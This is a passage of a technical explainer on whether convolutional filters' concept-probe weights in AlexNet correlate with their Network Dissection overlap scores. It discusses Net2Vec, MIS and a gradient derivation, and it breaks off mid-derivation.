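# How a convolutional filter's weight relates to how well it matches human concepts

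## What are a filter's weight and its interpretability score?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes a picture through layers of small pattern detectors called filters. Training determines what each filter detects, by gradually adjusting the network's parameters until its answers fit a large set of labelled pictures. Some of the resulting filters respond to things with an everyday name, such as dogs, wheels or the colour red, but many do not. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have ways to measure how closely a filter matches a nameable concept, and other ways to measure how much the filter matters. Whether the two go together is hard to determine, partly because "how much the filter matters" has at least four meanings.

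### Filters and activation maps

The most direct evidence concerns AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. It is small and not very accurate by current standards, but it is simple enough to describe in full.

A filter in AlexNet's first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 numbers, with one number for each of red, green and blue at every pixel in an 11 × 11 square. The network lays this block over a patch of the picture, multiplies each number by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the block. The network then moves the block four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The grid of totals from all positions is the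 filter's activation map.

Filters in the second layer do the same arithmetic on the first layer's 64 activation maps instead of on three colours, and each later layer works on the maps from the layer before it. After some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* gives the sizes of the five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The map sizes below are derived from that code for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, and the parameter counts leave out the added constant.

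| Layer | Filters | Block of parameters | Parameters per filter | Activation map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 363 | 55 × 55 |
| conv2 | 192 | 5 × 5 × 64 | 1,600 | 27 × 27 |
| conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 1,728 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 384 | 3,456 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 2,304 | 13 × 13 |

Versions of AlexNet differ in how many filters each layer has. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used one with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters in conv1 to conv5, so its "conv4" is a different set of filters from "conv4" in the table.

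### What "weight" can mean

The meaning closest to the question is the concept weight. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dogs in a picture using nothing but the activation maps of conv5. The network stays frozen, and the researcher trains a small linear model, a linear probe, that gives each filter a coefficient and adds up the results. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for hundreds of concepts. They first reduced each activation map to ones and zeros, with a one wherever the filter's response was unusually strong, and then predicted the concept's location as

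M = σ( w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + … + w_K·m_K )

where m_k is the reduced map of filter k, w_k is its concept weight, K is the number of filters in the layer, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Positions where M exceeds one half count as "dog". A filter has a separate concept weight for every concept, and the weight can be negative, in which case a strong response counts as evidence against the concept.

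Fong and Vedaldi also trained probes that predict only whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. These probes multiply each coefficient by the filter's average response, without first reducing the responses to ones and zeros. This affects comparisons between coefficients, because a filter with generally small responses needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect.

The kernel norm is much simpler: it is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's parameters. Each conv5 filter has 2,304 of them. Computing the norm requires no concepts or images. Because filters in different layers have different numbers of parameters, norms are comparable only within a layer.

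AlexNet itself has no single weight on the link from a conv5 filter to a class. Three fully connected layers stand between conv5 and the 1,000 classes, and every output of each layer depends on every input, so a filter influences the class "beagle" through thousands of paths. Some other designs do have such a weight, including a variant of AlexNet that Bau and colleagues built without the first two of those layers and with 768 filters in conv5. It averages each filter's activation map down to one number and connects those numbers directly to the classes, so each filter has exactly one weight per class.

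A probe can imitate such a link in a trained network. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba trained a linear classifier on the filters of ResNet-152, a much deeper network, to recognise human activities. For "walking the dog", the three filters with the largest weights were two dog detectors and a person detector. This example shows what a link between weight and meaning would look like, but a few chosen classes cannot establish that the link is general.

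To measure a filter's removal effect, the researcher switches the filter off by setting its activation map to zero, runs the test pictures again and records how far accuracy falls, either over all classes or for one class.

A filter can seem important by one of these measures and unimportant by another. Imagine a conv5 filter that responds to dogs' heads (the numbers here are invented). Its coefficient in the probe for "dog" is 1.5, the highest in the layer, and its coefficient in the probe for "bus" is −0.2. Its kernel norm is 20, below the layer's average of 30, because its inputs are already strong and small multipliers are enough. In a variant of the network with direct links to the classes, its weight for "beagle" is middling, because a dog's head distinguishes dogs from other things, but filters that respond to long ears do more to separate one breed from another. Switching the filter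 off lowers the network's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, since two other filters also respond to dogs' heads.

### Scoring a filter against labelled concepts

A filter's interpretability score usually comes from Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues. The method treats each filter as if it only outlined one concept in an image, and scores how well the outline matches that concept.

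Grading a filter requires images in which people have already marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues drew these images from five existing collections and named the dataset Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts of six types: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Software assigned the colour labels. Every concept appears in at least ten images.

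The researcher runs all of these images through the network, without training it further, and records each filter's activation map for each image. The method then sets each filter's threshold at the value that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, counting every position in every image. A conv5 filter produces 169 responses per image, or about ten million over the whole of Broden, and about 50,000 of them exceed the threshold, which is less than one position per image on average. Because each filter has its own threshold, a filter with weak responses throughout is not at a disadvantage to one with strong responses.

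A 13 × 13 map is far coarser than the labels, so the method enlarges it to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between neighbouring positions with weighted averages. Pixels at or above the threshold form the filter's mask. (Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold first and enlarge afterwards, so their scores for the same filter would differ a little.)

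The overlap score, intersection over union or IoU, then compares the mask M with the area L that people labelled as the concept:

IoU = (pixels in both M and L, summed over images) / (pixels in M or L or both, summed over images)

The score runs from 0, when the filter's active region and the concept share no pixels, to 1, when they match exactly. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same type as the concept, so a texture detector isn't penalized for images that nobody labelled for textures.

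Suppose a filter is scored for the concept "dog" on three images. In the first, the dog covers 2,000 pixels and the mask covers 300, of which 240 lie on the dog. The intersection is 240 and the union is 2,000 + 300 − 240 = 2,060. The second image has a dog of 1,500 pixels and no mask, so it adds 1,500 to the union and nothing to the intersection. The third has no dog, but the mask covers 200 pixels of a cat, which adds 200 to the union. The score is 240 / 3,760, or about 0.064. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, so they would leave out the third image and get 240 / 3,560, or about 0.067. For the same masks, their score is never lower than the original, because it ignores mask pixels on images without the concept.

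Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. The invented filter above passes by that rule, even though its score looks like a failing one. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical critique from 2023, criticizes the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.30.

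Much of the explanation is that the threshold fixes the mask at roughly 0.5% of the total area, whatever the concept, and a mask much smaller or larger than the concept cannot score high. Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels, with sky, a very common concept, on 5,000 of them and the filter's mask on 500. If every pixel of the mask lay on sky, the IoU would still be only 500 / 5,000 = 0.10. A mask scattered at random would hit about 25 sky pixels and score 0.005. To reach 0.05, the filter needs about 262 of its 500 pixels on sky, more than half, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A score of 0.05 is therefore a real match for a concept of that size.

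Most objects are far rarer than sky. Bau and colleagues give an average of 491 images per object concept, which is under 1% of Broden, and an object usually fills only part of each image, so the filter's mask is often larger than the area the concept covers. If the concept covers 100 of the 100,000 pixels, a 500-pixel mask that covers all of it still scores only 100 / 500 = 0.20. To score 0.05, the mask must cover 29 of the concept's 100 pixels, where chance would give less than one. The mask's other 471 pixels lie on something else, which supports the critique that a filter can pass as a detector for a concept that makes up only a small part of what it responds to. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of networks stable. A correlation between weight and score doesn't need a cut-off, since it uses the IoU values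 themselves.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports high scores, above 0.25, for bus and airplane detectors in two deeper networks. A high score doesn't mean that a filter matches only one concept. Network Dissection labels each filter with its best match only, which can hide near-ties. For example, *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* (Fong and Vedaldi) lists an AlexNet filter that scores 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows. The filter seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals, for which Broden has no label.

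Bau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the automatic labels. They showed raters 15 images per filter, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only filters that people could describe. In conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels are decent in the last convolutional layer and poor in the first, where Broden's colours and textures are too limited to describe what the filters detect.

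### A score that needs no labels

Network Dissection will give a low score to a filter that responds to a regular pattern Broden doesn't include. The machine interpretability score (MIS) avoids this problem by not using concepts. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) based the score on a test that Borowski and colleagues had designed for human participants.

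A participant in that test sees nine images that activate a filter strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one that activates the filter strongly and one that activates it weakly, and have to pick the strong one. Someone who has grasped the pattern will usually be right, even if they can't name it. Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Write E⁺ for the nine strong examples, E⁻ for the nine weak ones, q⁺ and q⁻ for the new images, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image and a set. The estimated chance of a right answer is

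p = σ( α · [ ( s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) ) − ( s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻) ) ] )

The first difference measures how much more the strong new image resembles the strong examples than the weak ones, and the subtracted difference measures the same for the weak new image. The further apart the two differences are, the easier the choice. The constant α sets how quickly p rises, and is the only part of the formula that the researchers fitted to human answers, using 5% of the rated filters. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such tasks. For a convolutional filter, "activation" here means the average of the whole activation map, so the pattern's position in the picture does not affect it.

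The researchers checked the score against existing human ratings from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which supplied more than 130,000 responses. Over the 767 rated units (filters and their counterparts in other kinds of network), the correlation between MIS and human success was 0.80. This is close to 0.82, the highest correlation possible in a simulation of the noise from having only about 30 human answers per unit.

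Zimmermann and colleagues then tested MIS predictions on units that nobody had rated. They chose the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks, and gave the test to 236 new participants. People did much better on the high-scoring units, and the correlation between MIS and their performance was 0.85. Picking extremes tends to raise a correlation, so the earlier figure of 0.80 is a better guide to ordinary filters.

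Predicting a model's behaviour is still a standard test of whether people understand it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, measures an explanation's usefulness by how much it raises people's chance of predicting what a model will do. But the MIS and the IoU measure different things, so a filter that detects a kind of swirl with no name can have an MIS near 1 and a low IoU with every concept.

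### The question

IoU is also defined for a filter and a concept together, like a concept weight, while MIS is defined for the filter alone, like a kernel norm. It therefore generally makes sense to compare IoU with concept weights and MIS with kernel norms.

In conv5 of AlexNet, each of the 256 filters has a concept weight and an IoU for the concept "dog". These pairs make 256 points on a scatter plot, and a correlation coefficient measures how consistently one value rises with the other. Fong and Vedaldi had 682 concepts with pixel-level labels, so each layer has 682 such plots. Plotting kernel norm against MIS gives one plot per layer. The removal effect can give one plot per class or one per layer, depending on whether it measures the damage to a single class or to overall accuracy. Each plot shows whether, within a layer, filters with larger weights tend to have higher scores.

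## Do the filters that best match a concept get the largest weights?

In AlexNet, the filters that best match a concept usually get the largest weights. Fong and Vedaldi trained a probe for each of the 682 Broden concepts with pixel-level labels, then checked whether the filters with larger weights in each probe also had higher overlap scores. In the last three convolutional layers, weights and overlap scores were related for about four in five concepts. They report this check in one short passage, but their main argument is that studying filters one at a time gives a poor picture of how a network represents concepts.

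Conv5 has 256 filters, so if it represents most of the 682 concepts, it cannot have a separate filter for each and must represent at least some of them through combinations of filters. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to measure how much of a concept a single filter captures and how much requires a combination. Their method, Net2Vec, describes each concept by a vector of the weights that the layer's filters receive in that concept's probe.

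### How Net2Vec learns the weights

For the concept "dog", the method takes the Broden images that contain a dog and divides them into a training set and a validation set. A filter "fires" at a position if its map of ones and zeros has a one there. The probe adds up the weights of the filters that fire and puts the sum through σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) to get M. A position counts as dog if M is above one half. Since σ(0) is one half and the formula has no added constant, this happens when the positive weights of the filters that fire there outweigh the negative ones. For example, if two filters with weights of 1.5 and −0.2 fire, the sum is 1.3 and the position counts as dog, but if only the second fires, the sum is −0.2 and the position doesn't count.

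If no filter fires at a position, the sum is zero and the position cannot count as dog, whatever the weights are. This must happen often, because each of the 256 conv5 filters fires at only 0.5% of positions across Broden, an average of 256 × 0.005 = 1.28 filters per position.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. Fong and Vedaldi give it as

loss = −(1/N) · Σ [ α·M·L + (1 − α)·(1 − M)·(1 − L) ]

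Here L is 1 on pixels that people labelled as dog and 0 elsewhere, N is the number of training images, and the sum runs over all their pixels. The first term rewards a high M on the dog, and the second rewards a low M everywhere else. (The paper calls this a binary cross-entropy, which would normally contain the logarithms of M and 1 − M, but the printed formula has none.)

α corrects for the size of the concept. It equals one minus the average fraction of the image that the concept fills. If dogs fill 20% of the average dog picture, α is 0.8, and each dog pixel counts four times as much as each background pixel. For a concept that fills 1% of the picture, the ratio is 99 to 1. Without the correction, a probe for a small concept could reach a low loss by never predicting the concept.

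Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights with stochastic gradient descent, which changes them slightly after each small batch of images. They used batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.0001, a momentum of 0.9 (each change carries over most of the previous one) and 30 passes through the training set. They then computed overlap scores on the validation images. For comparison, they also chose the best single filter for each concept on the training images and scored it on the validation images.

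Training the dog probe and scoring filters for "dog" both use only pictures that contain a dog. Firing on cats as well as dogs counts against a filter only when a cat is in the same picture as a dog. A large weight therefore means the filter helps separate dogs from what usually surrounds them, which is easier than telling dogs from everything else.

For the probes that predict only whether a concept appears somewhere in an image, Fong and Vedaldi used 1,189 concepts, including scenes and textures, and drew images with and without the concept equally often. The formula for these probes adds a constant, and the loss is a cross-entropy that includes the logarithms. The learning rate was much higher, at 0.1, and fell to 0.01 halfway through training.

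Probes that locate a concept and probes that only detect its presence give the same filters different weights. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weight vector for "dog" with those for other concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Among conv5 probes that locate concepts, the nearest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Among probes that only detect a concept's presence, the nearest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). This makes sense because the pixels of a dog look much like the pixels of a cat, while a muzzle somewhere in the picture is good evidence that a dog is there too. A filter's weight for "dog" therefore depends on the task, and the correlation test used the weights from the locating task.

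### The correlation

For each concept and each layer, Fong and Vedaldi computed the correlation across filters between a filter's IoU score on the validation images and its weight, with negative weights set to zero.

Negative weights are replaced because IoU cannot fall below zero. A filter that has a large negative weight for "dog", perhaps because it fires on grass, has an IoU near zero, and so does a filter that has nothing to do with dogs. The two filters can therefore have very different weights but nearly the same IoU.

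The paper prints two of the scatter plots, for "dog" and "airplane". Fong and Vedaldi describe the relationship as often strong and linear, and they observe that the score appears to follow the weight once negative weights are set to zero. In other words, the score rises with the weight when the weight is positive and stays low when it is negative, no matter how negative.

Over all concepts, the correlation was significant at p < 0.01 for about 80% of them from conv3 onwards, and for fewer in the first two layers. If weight and score were unrelated, a correlation strong enough to pass that bar would turn up for about one concept in a hundred, or 7 of the 682. In conv5 it turned up for about 560. (The exact figure, 82.47%, does not correspond to a whole number of concepts out of 682, so a few must have dropped out. One possible reason is that a correlation is undefined when every filter scores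 zero.)

So the relationship extends beyond a few well-chosen concepts. Its strength is hard to judge, because the paper reports only how many correlations reached p < 0.01, not how large they were. With 256 filters, a Pearson correlation of about 0.16 is enough to reach that threshold, yet it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The 82% that reached it could be mostly strong correlations, like those described for "dog" and "airplane", or mostly weak ones. We can't tell from the two printed examples, since authors tend to choose clear ones.

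Fong and Vedaldi don't give confidence intervals either, and they don't list the roughly 120 concepts in conv5 for which the correlation fell short. They didn't repeat the test on other networks, although the paper applies Net2Vec to the larger VGG16 and GoogLeNet and to five versions of AlexNet trained without human labels. The significance test also assumes that the filters are independent, but filters in the same layer are not.

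A remark in the supplement more directly addresses whether the filter with the largest weight also has the highest IoU. In one experiment, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filter whose weight had the largest absolute value. They note that "in a few cases" this was not the filter with the highest IoU. They mention this only to explain why two of their charts disagree, and they give no count. The charts cover 20 everyday concepts, such as "cow", "sofa" and "train". Still, "a few cases" implies that the same filter usually ranked first on both measures, which would almost never happen by chance with 256 filters in conv5. Some of the exceptions may be filters with large negative weights, which count against the concept, since the ranking ignores the sign of the weight.

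### A filter's share of a concept

Fong and Vedaldi took the correlation as a reason to connect the two ways of looking at a network. If a filter's own score indicates how much weight it would get in a combination, either number can be used to express how much the filter contributes to a concept. They proposed two measures:

- The weight share is |w_k| divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all filters in the layer.
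- The overlap ratio is the IoU of the single filter divided by the IoU of the whole weighted combination.

The second formula is given for a concept's best filter, but it works for any filter. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has only four filters, their combination reaches an IoU of 0.24 for "dog", and the absolute values of their weights add up to 3.0.

| Filter | Weight | Weight share | IoU alone | Overlap ratio |
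|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 50% | 0.18 | 75% |
| B | 0.9 | 30% | 0.12 | 50% |
| C | 0.4 | 13% | 0.06 | 25% |
| D | −0.2 | 7% | 0.00 | 0% |

Both measures rank the filters in the same order, but the amounts differ. The weight shares add up to 100% by construction, while the overlap ratios add up to 150% because A and B cover some of the same dog pixels and the combination gains from those pixels only once. Filter D gets 7% of the weight for ruling pixels out, which the overlap ratio doesn't measure.

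Within one concept, each measure divides every filter's value by one constant, which doesn't change correlations. The correlation between the two measures is therefore the same as the correlation between |w| and IoU. Fong and Vedaldi tested max(w, 0) instead of |w|, so their result supports the weight share for filters A to C but not for filters like D.

The weight share has another weakness in a real layer, which has hundreds of filters. Adding 250 more filters to the example, each with a weight of 0.01, raises the sum of the absolute weights from 3.0 to 5.5 and lowers A's share from 50% to 27%. But on average only one or two of the new filters fire at any position, and they shift the probe's sum there by only 0.01 or 0.02, so its predictions and the overlap ratio would hardly change.

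Fong and Vedaldi do not list either measure for individual filters, but their averages give an idea of the overlap ratio. In the last convolutional layers of networks trained on labelled images, the best single filter scored a quarter to a half as high as the combination. In the five AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as predicting the sound that goes with a picture, it scored only a sixth to a fifth as high. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that these networks spread concepts over more filters. Weight and score could be correlated in both kinds of network, but the top filter would matter much less in the networks trained without human labels.

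### Combinations against the best filter

For most concepts, the probe that used every filter in the layer did at least as well on the validation images as the best single filter. Fong and Vedaldi give these percentages of concepts for AlexNet:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the concept (IoU) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting its presence (accuracy) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

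Combining filters raised the IoU by up to 0.4 for certain concepts, which is more than most single filters score. Even colours, which one might expect a single filter to handle, improved by up to four times.

A single filter is itself a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so a probe with access to every filter should be able to do at least as well as any single filter. When it does worse, either the training failed to find good weights or the weights fitted the training images too closely. Fong and Vedaldi found signs of both. Most of the concepts for which the probe did worse in the locating task either had few training images, typically between 10 and 100, or filled less than 1% of the picture on average.

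Small concepts are a particular problem in conv5, where a concept that fills 1% of the picture covers fewer than two of a map's 169 positions. Fong and Vedaldi say that this low resolution makes the size-weighted loss difficult and unstable to optimise. The loss formula also implies that marking a pixel as the concept lowers the expected loss whenever the chance that the pixel belongs to the concept is greater than 1 − α, which is 1% for a concept that fills 1% of the picture. Weights that do well on the loss can therefore produce a mask that spreads well beyond the concept, which lowers its IoU. A single filter avoids this problem because its mask has a fixed size.

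In the task of detecting a concept's presence, almost all failures came from a lack of data. Of the 133 concepts for which the conv5 combination did worse, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100.

These failures also affect the correlation, which depends on weights from the same training. In conv5, the combination of filters did worse than the best single filter for about 166 concepts, and about 120 concepts lacked a significant correlation. Many concepts are plausibly in both groups, but the paper does not report the overlap. If so, the missing correlations would reflect poorly trained probes more than a real mismatch between a filter's weight and how well it matches the concept.

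### How many filters a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi also ranked the filters of conv5 by the absolute value of their weights for a concept, kept only the top few and trained a new probe on those. Repeating this with more and more filters shows where extra filters stop helping.

For locating a concept, the average IoU peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For detecting whether a concept is present, performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most types of concept and by about 15 for scenes. Adding filters beyond the peak worsened the results for locating parts and materials. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable training, because object parts are small, materials differ most from the objects in ImageNet, and each extra filter adds another weight to learn.

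The averages combine concepts that behaved quite differently. Scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as filters were added. "Bird" and "cow" peaked after a few filters and then slipped a little, while "tv monitor" fell sharply. "Bottle" and "chair" scored poorly throughout and did best with a single filter, perhaps because their images come from more than one of Broden's source collections and may be labeled inconsistently.

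In the experiment, the 16 filters with the largest weights locate an object about as well as all 256, which would not happen if large weights were mostly noise. For objects, a large weight therefore marks a filter that really helps. Colours need half the layer, so even the top filter for "red" in conv5 probably contributes only a little. Fong and Vedaldi did not run the same experiment with filters ranked by IoU, which would have shown whether the best-matching filters work as well as those with the largest weights.

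Fong and Vedaldi also tested the best filter on individual images. In many images that contained the concept, the filter scored an IoU of exactly zero, often because none of its responses passed the threshold. This doesn't show in the overall score, which adds up pixels over all images before dividing. Fong and Vedaldi then took the dog and airplane images on which each method scored above zero and sorted them from worst to best. The combination's masks were informative for most of these images, even near the bottom of the ranking, while the single filter's masks made sense only towards the top.

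The concept "train" is an extreme case. Filter 96 has the best overlap score for trains in conv5, but when Fong and Vedaldi sorted all the images by how strongly they activated this filter, the first one with a train ranked 27th. The images that best fit the weighted combination mostly showed trains or things that look a bit like trains, such as buses, though one showed a washing machine. A filter can rank first for a concept because the other 255 are worse, and in that case a large weight is poor evidence of what the filter mainly detects.

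### Filters that serve several concepts

The numbers of filters and concepts that motivated Net2Vec also mean that some filters must be the best match for more than one concept. If the 682 concepts were spread evenly, each conv5 filter would be the best match for 2.7 of them, and each of the 64 conv1 filters for 10.7. The actual distribution was much less even. About 15% of conv1 filters were each the best match for at least 20 concepts, while many filters in the other layers were not the best match for any.

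A filter can be the best match in its layer for many concepts and still match some of them poorly. The supplement lists a conv1 filter that was the best for 25 concepts. It scored 0.25 for "aquarium" and 0.21 for "swimming pool", so it probably responds to blue or blue-green areas. But it was also the best for "lake", at 0.01, and for "wave", at 0.0000. Another filter in the layer was the best for "leaves", at 0.19, and for "green", at only 0.04. When every filter scores near zero for a concept, the order of the scores is mostly noise, so the weights have little to correlate with.

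In conv5, 13 filters had an IoU above 0.15 for two or more concepts, on both the training and the validation images. They include filter 66, which seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals and has nearly equal scores for sheep, horses and cows. Several other filters also matched related concepts. One scored 0.26 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog". Another matched six textures made of repeated elements, including "polka-dotted" (0.47), "honeycombed" (0.42) and "dotted" (0.37). Broden labels textures for whole images, so the score of 0.47 means that the filter fired over 47% of the area of the polka-dotted images, compared with 0.5% of the area of all images. A few combinations are harder to explain, such as "washer" (0.18) and "tunnel" (0.21), although both often contain a dark round opening.

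Sharing does not in itself weaken the correlation between weight and score, because each concept has its own probe. Filter 66 can have a large weight for sheep, another for horses and a third for cows, each in line with its IoU. But a large weight for cows does not show that the filter can tell cows from horses. The cow probe's training images all contain cows, and few are likely to contain horses as well, so training does little to lower the weight of a filter that cannot tell the two apart. The weight vectors for "dog" and "cat" are highly similar, which fits this, since the two probes rely on many of the same filters.

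Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggested reversing Net2Vec by combining the labelled maps of many concepts to predict one filter's activation. This probe would deal with sharing more directly. For filter 66, it would measure how much of the activation "sheep", "horse" and "cow" each explain once the others are taken into account.

### Later networks

AlexNet was already old in 2018, and the deeper networks that followed it are built differently. Fong listed as future work comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeated the correlation test on a newer network. Researchers still use Net2Vec and similar methods, but for other purposes.

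The closest study is *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes based on Net2Vec for more than 50 concepts on seven network architectures, then cut the labelled objects out of their pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The probes often depended on the background, and some did noticeably worse on road scenes. An animal probe trained mostly on pictures of fields could therefore miss an animal on a road. This means that a filter's weight for a concept depends partly on the pictures used to train the probe. The same filter might get a different weight if the dogs in Broden had different backgrounds. IoU also depends on the pictures, but a change of background need not change both by the same amount.

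Schwalbe and colleagues also mention that a concept's weight vector is commonly read as a guide to which filters respond most to the concept. The AlexNet correlations are direct evidence that this reading is roughly right, at least for that network. However, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes Net2Vec as a way to compare whole layers, "not meant for component-level analysis". That description fits the Net2Vec paper's emphasis, but Fong and Vedaldi did propose their two share measures for single filters.

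Researchers have also trained linear concept probes on ResNet-50. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that the quality of the training data was critical to how well such probes line up with the objects they are supposed to find. Some probes also picked up spurious signals from the upper corners of the image, which the paper links to the padding that convolutional layers add around the edges. Such a probe could give weight to a filter that responds to a corner but doesn't match the concept. A repeat of the AlexNet test on ResNet-50 would need to check for this before using the weights to measure what the filters detect.

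## Why would weight and overlap go together?

Part of the correlation that Fong and Vedaldi found follows from how weight and overlap are calculated. A filter's concept weight and its overlap score both depend on how many of the pixels where it fires belong to the concept, and this count affects the weight from the first training step. Some correlation would therefore appear even in a layer with random parameters. As training continues, the weight also comes to depend on the layer's other filters, while the overlap score does not, so the two can diverge.

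### The first training step

Suppose all of a probe's weights start at zero. The weighted sum is then zero everywhere, and the prediction M is one half at every pixel. The slope of σ is M(1 − M), which is 1/4 here. A small rise in filter k's weight therefore raises M by a quarter as much at every pixel where the filter fires, and has no effect elsewhere.

Whether that lowers the loss depends on three quantities, counted over the training images:

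- i_k is the number of pixels where filter k fires on the concept.
- a_k is the number of pixels where it fires at all.
- b is the concept's share of all pixels.

In the Net2Vec loss, raising M is worth α on a concept pixel and costs 1 − α on any other pixel. Since α is one minus the concept's share, these amounts are 1 − b and b. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how quickly the loss falls, so the first step for filter k is proportional to

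(1 − b)·i_k − b·(a_k − i_k) = i_k − b·a_k

The printed loss lacks the logarithms of a true cross-entropy, but adding them only doubles the step for every filter.

If a filter were active at random pixels, a fraction b of them would fall inside the concept, so the overlap expected by chance is b·a_k. The first step is proportional to how much the actual overlap exceeds this. The weight becomes positive exactly when the filter's precision, i_k / a_k, is greater than b.

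Suppose a dog covers 1,000 of 10,000 pixels, so b is 0.1. Filters A, B and C each fire on 50 pixels, of which 40, 20 and 4 lie on the dog. By chance, 5 of each filter's pixels would lie on the dog. The first steps are proportional to each filter's count minus 5, which gives 35, 15 and −1. The IoUs are 40 / 1,010, 20 / 1,030 and 4 / 1,046, or about 0.040, 0.019 and 0.004. Plotted against the first steps, the IoUs lie almost exactly on a straight line.

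The line is so straight because the three filters fire on equal areas. With equal areas, the step and the IoU both rise with i_k and depend on nothing else about the filter. Net2Vec comes close to this because it sets each filter's threshold so that the filter fires on 0.5% of all positions in Broden. In pictures of one concept, though, the areas can differ a lot. Suppose filter D fires on 400 of the 10,000 pixels and hits the dog on 45. Its IoU is 45 / 1,355, or 0.033, well above B's, because it covers more of the dog. But its first step is only 45 − 40 = 5, a third of B's, because it is barely better than chance at telling dog from background.

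### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation does not account for enlarging coarse activation maps to the size of the picture. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), which builds on Net2Vec, notes that Net2Vec enlarges the map before applying σ. It argues that this gives too much influence to pixels on the border between positive and negative predictions, so it applies σ first. The order does not affect the first step, because M is still one half everywhere and there is no such border. Enlarging a filter's map blurs its edges into fractions, so i_k and a_k become sums of fractions instead of whole counts, but the formula stays the same.

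*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* also trains mainly on a Dice loss, which rewards overlap directly. For the usual form of that loss, the first step is again the overlap minus a multiple of the firing area, but the multiple is b / (1 + 2b) instead of b (0.083 instead of 0.1 in the example). So the link between the first step and overlap isn't specific to Net2Vec's loss.

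For rare concepts, the first step may still matter a great deal after 30 passes through the training images. With batches of 64 images, a concept with 64 or fewer training images gets one step per pass, or 30 steps in all. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels and looks like the example, the loss adds up pixels as in the printed formula, and A and B never fire at the same place. With Net2Vec's learning rate and momentum, A's weight reaches about 0.19 after 30 steps. M has risen only from 0.50 to 0.55 where A fires, and the slope of σ has hardly changed, so each step has been nearly the same as the first, apart from the build-up of momentum. The final weights are therefore still almost proportional to 35, 15 and −1.

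A concept with 500 training images gets 240 steps. Under the same assumptions, A's weight reaches about 1.6 and B's about 0.8. Their ratio has fallen only from 2.3 to 2.0, so the first step still accounts for most of the difference.

Fong and Vedaldi do not state the starting weights. If they used small random values, as is common, each filter's first step starts from a random number. For example, a standard PyTorch layer with 256 inputs starts with weights between about −0.06 and 0.06. A's 0.19 would still stand out after 30 steps, but C's movement of −0.005 would be too small to distinguish from the random variation in starting weights. Most of a layer's filters probably resemble C for any given concept. Random starting weights could therefore weaken the correlation for rare concepts, which may be one reason why some concepts in conv5 had no significant correlation.

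### What changes as training continues

With a true cross-entropy loss, a filter that fires where no other filter does has a best weight, at which training would eventually settle. If p is the filter's precision, this weight is

w = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( b / (1 − b) )

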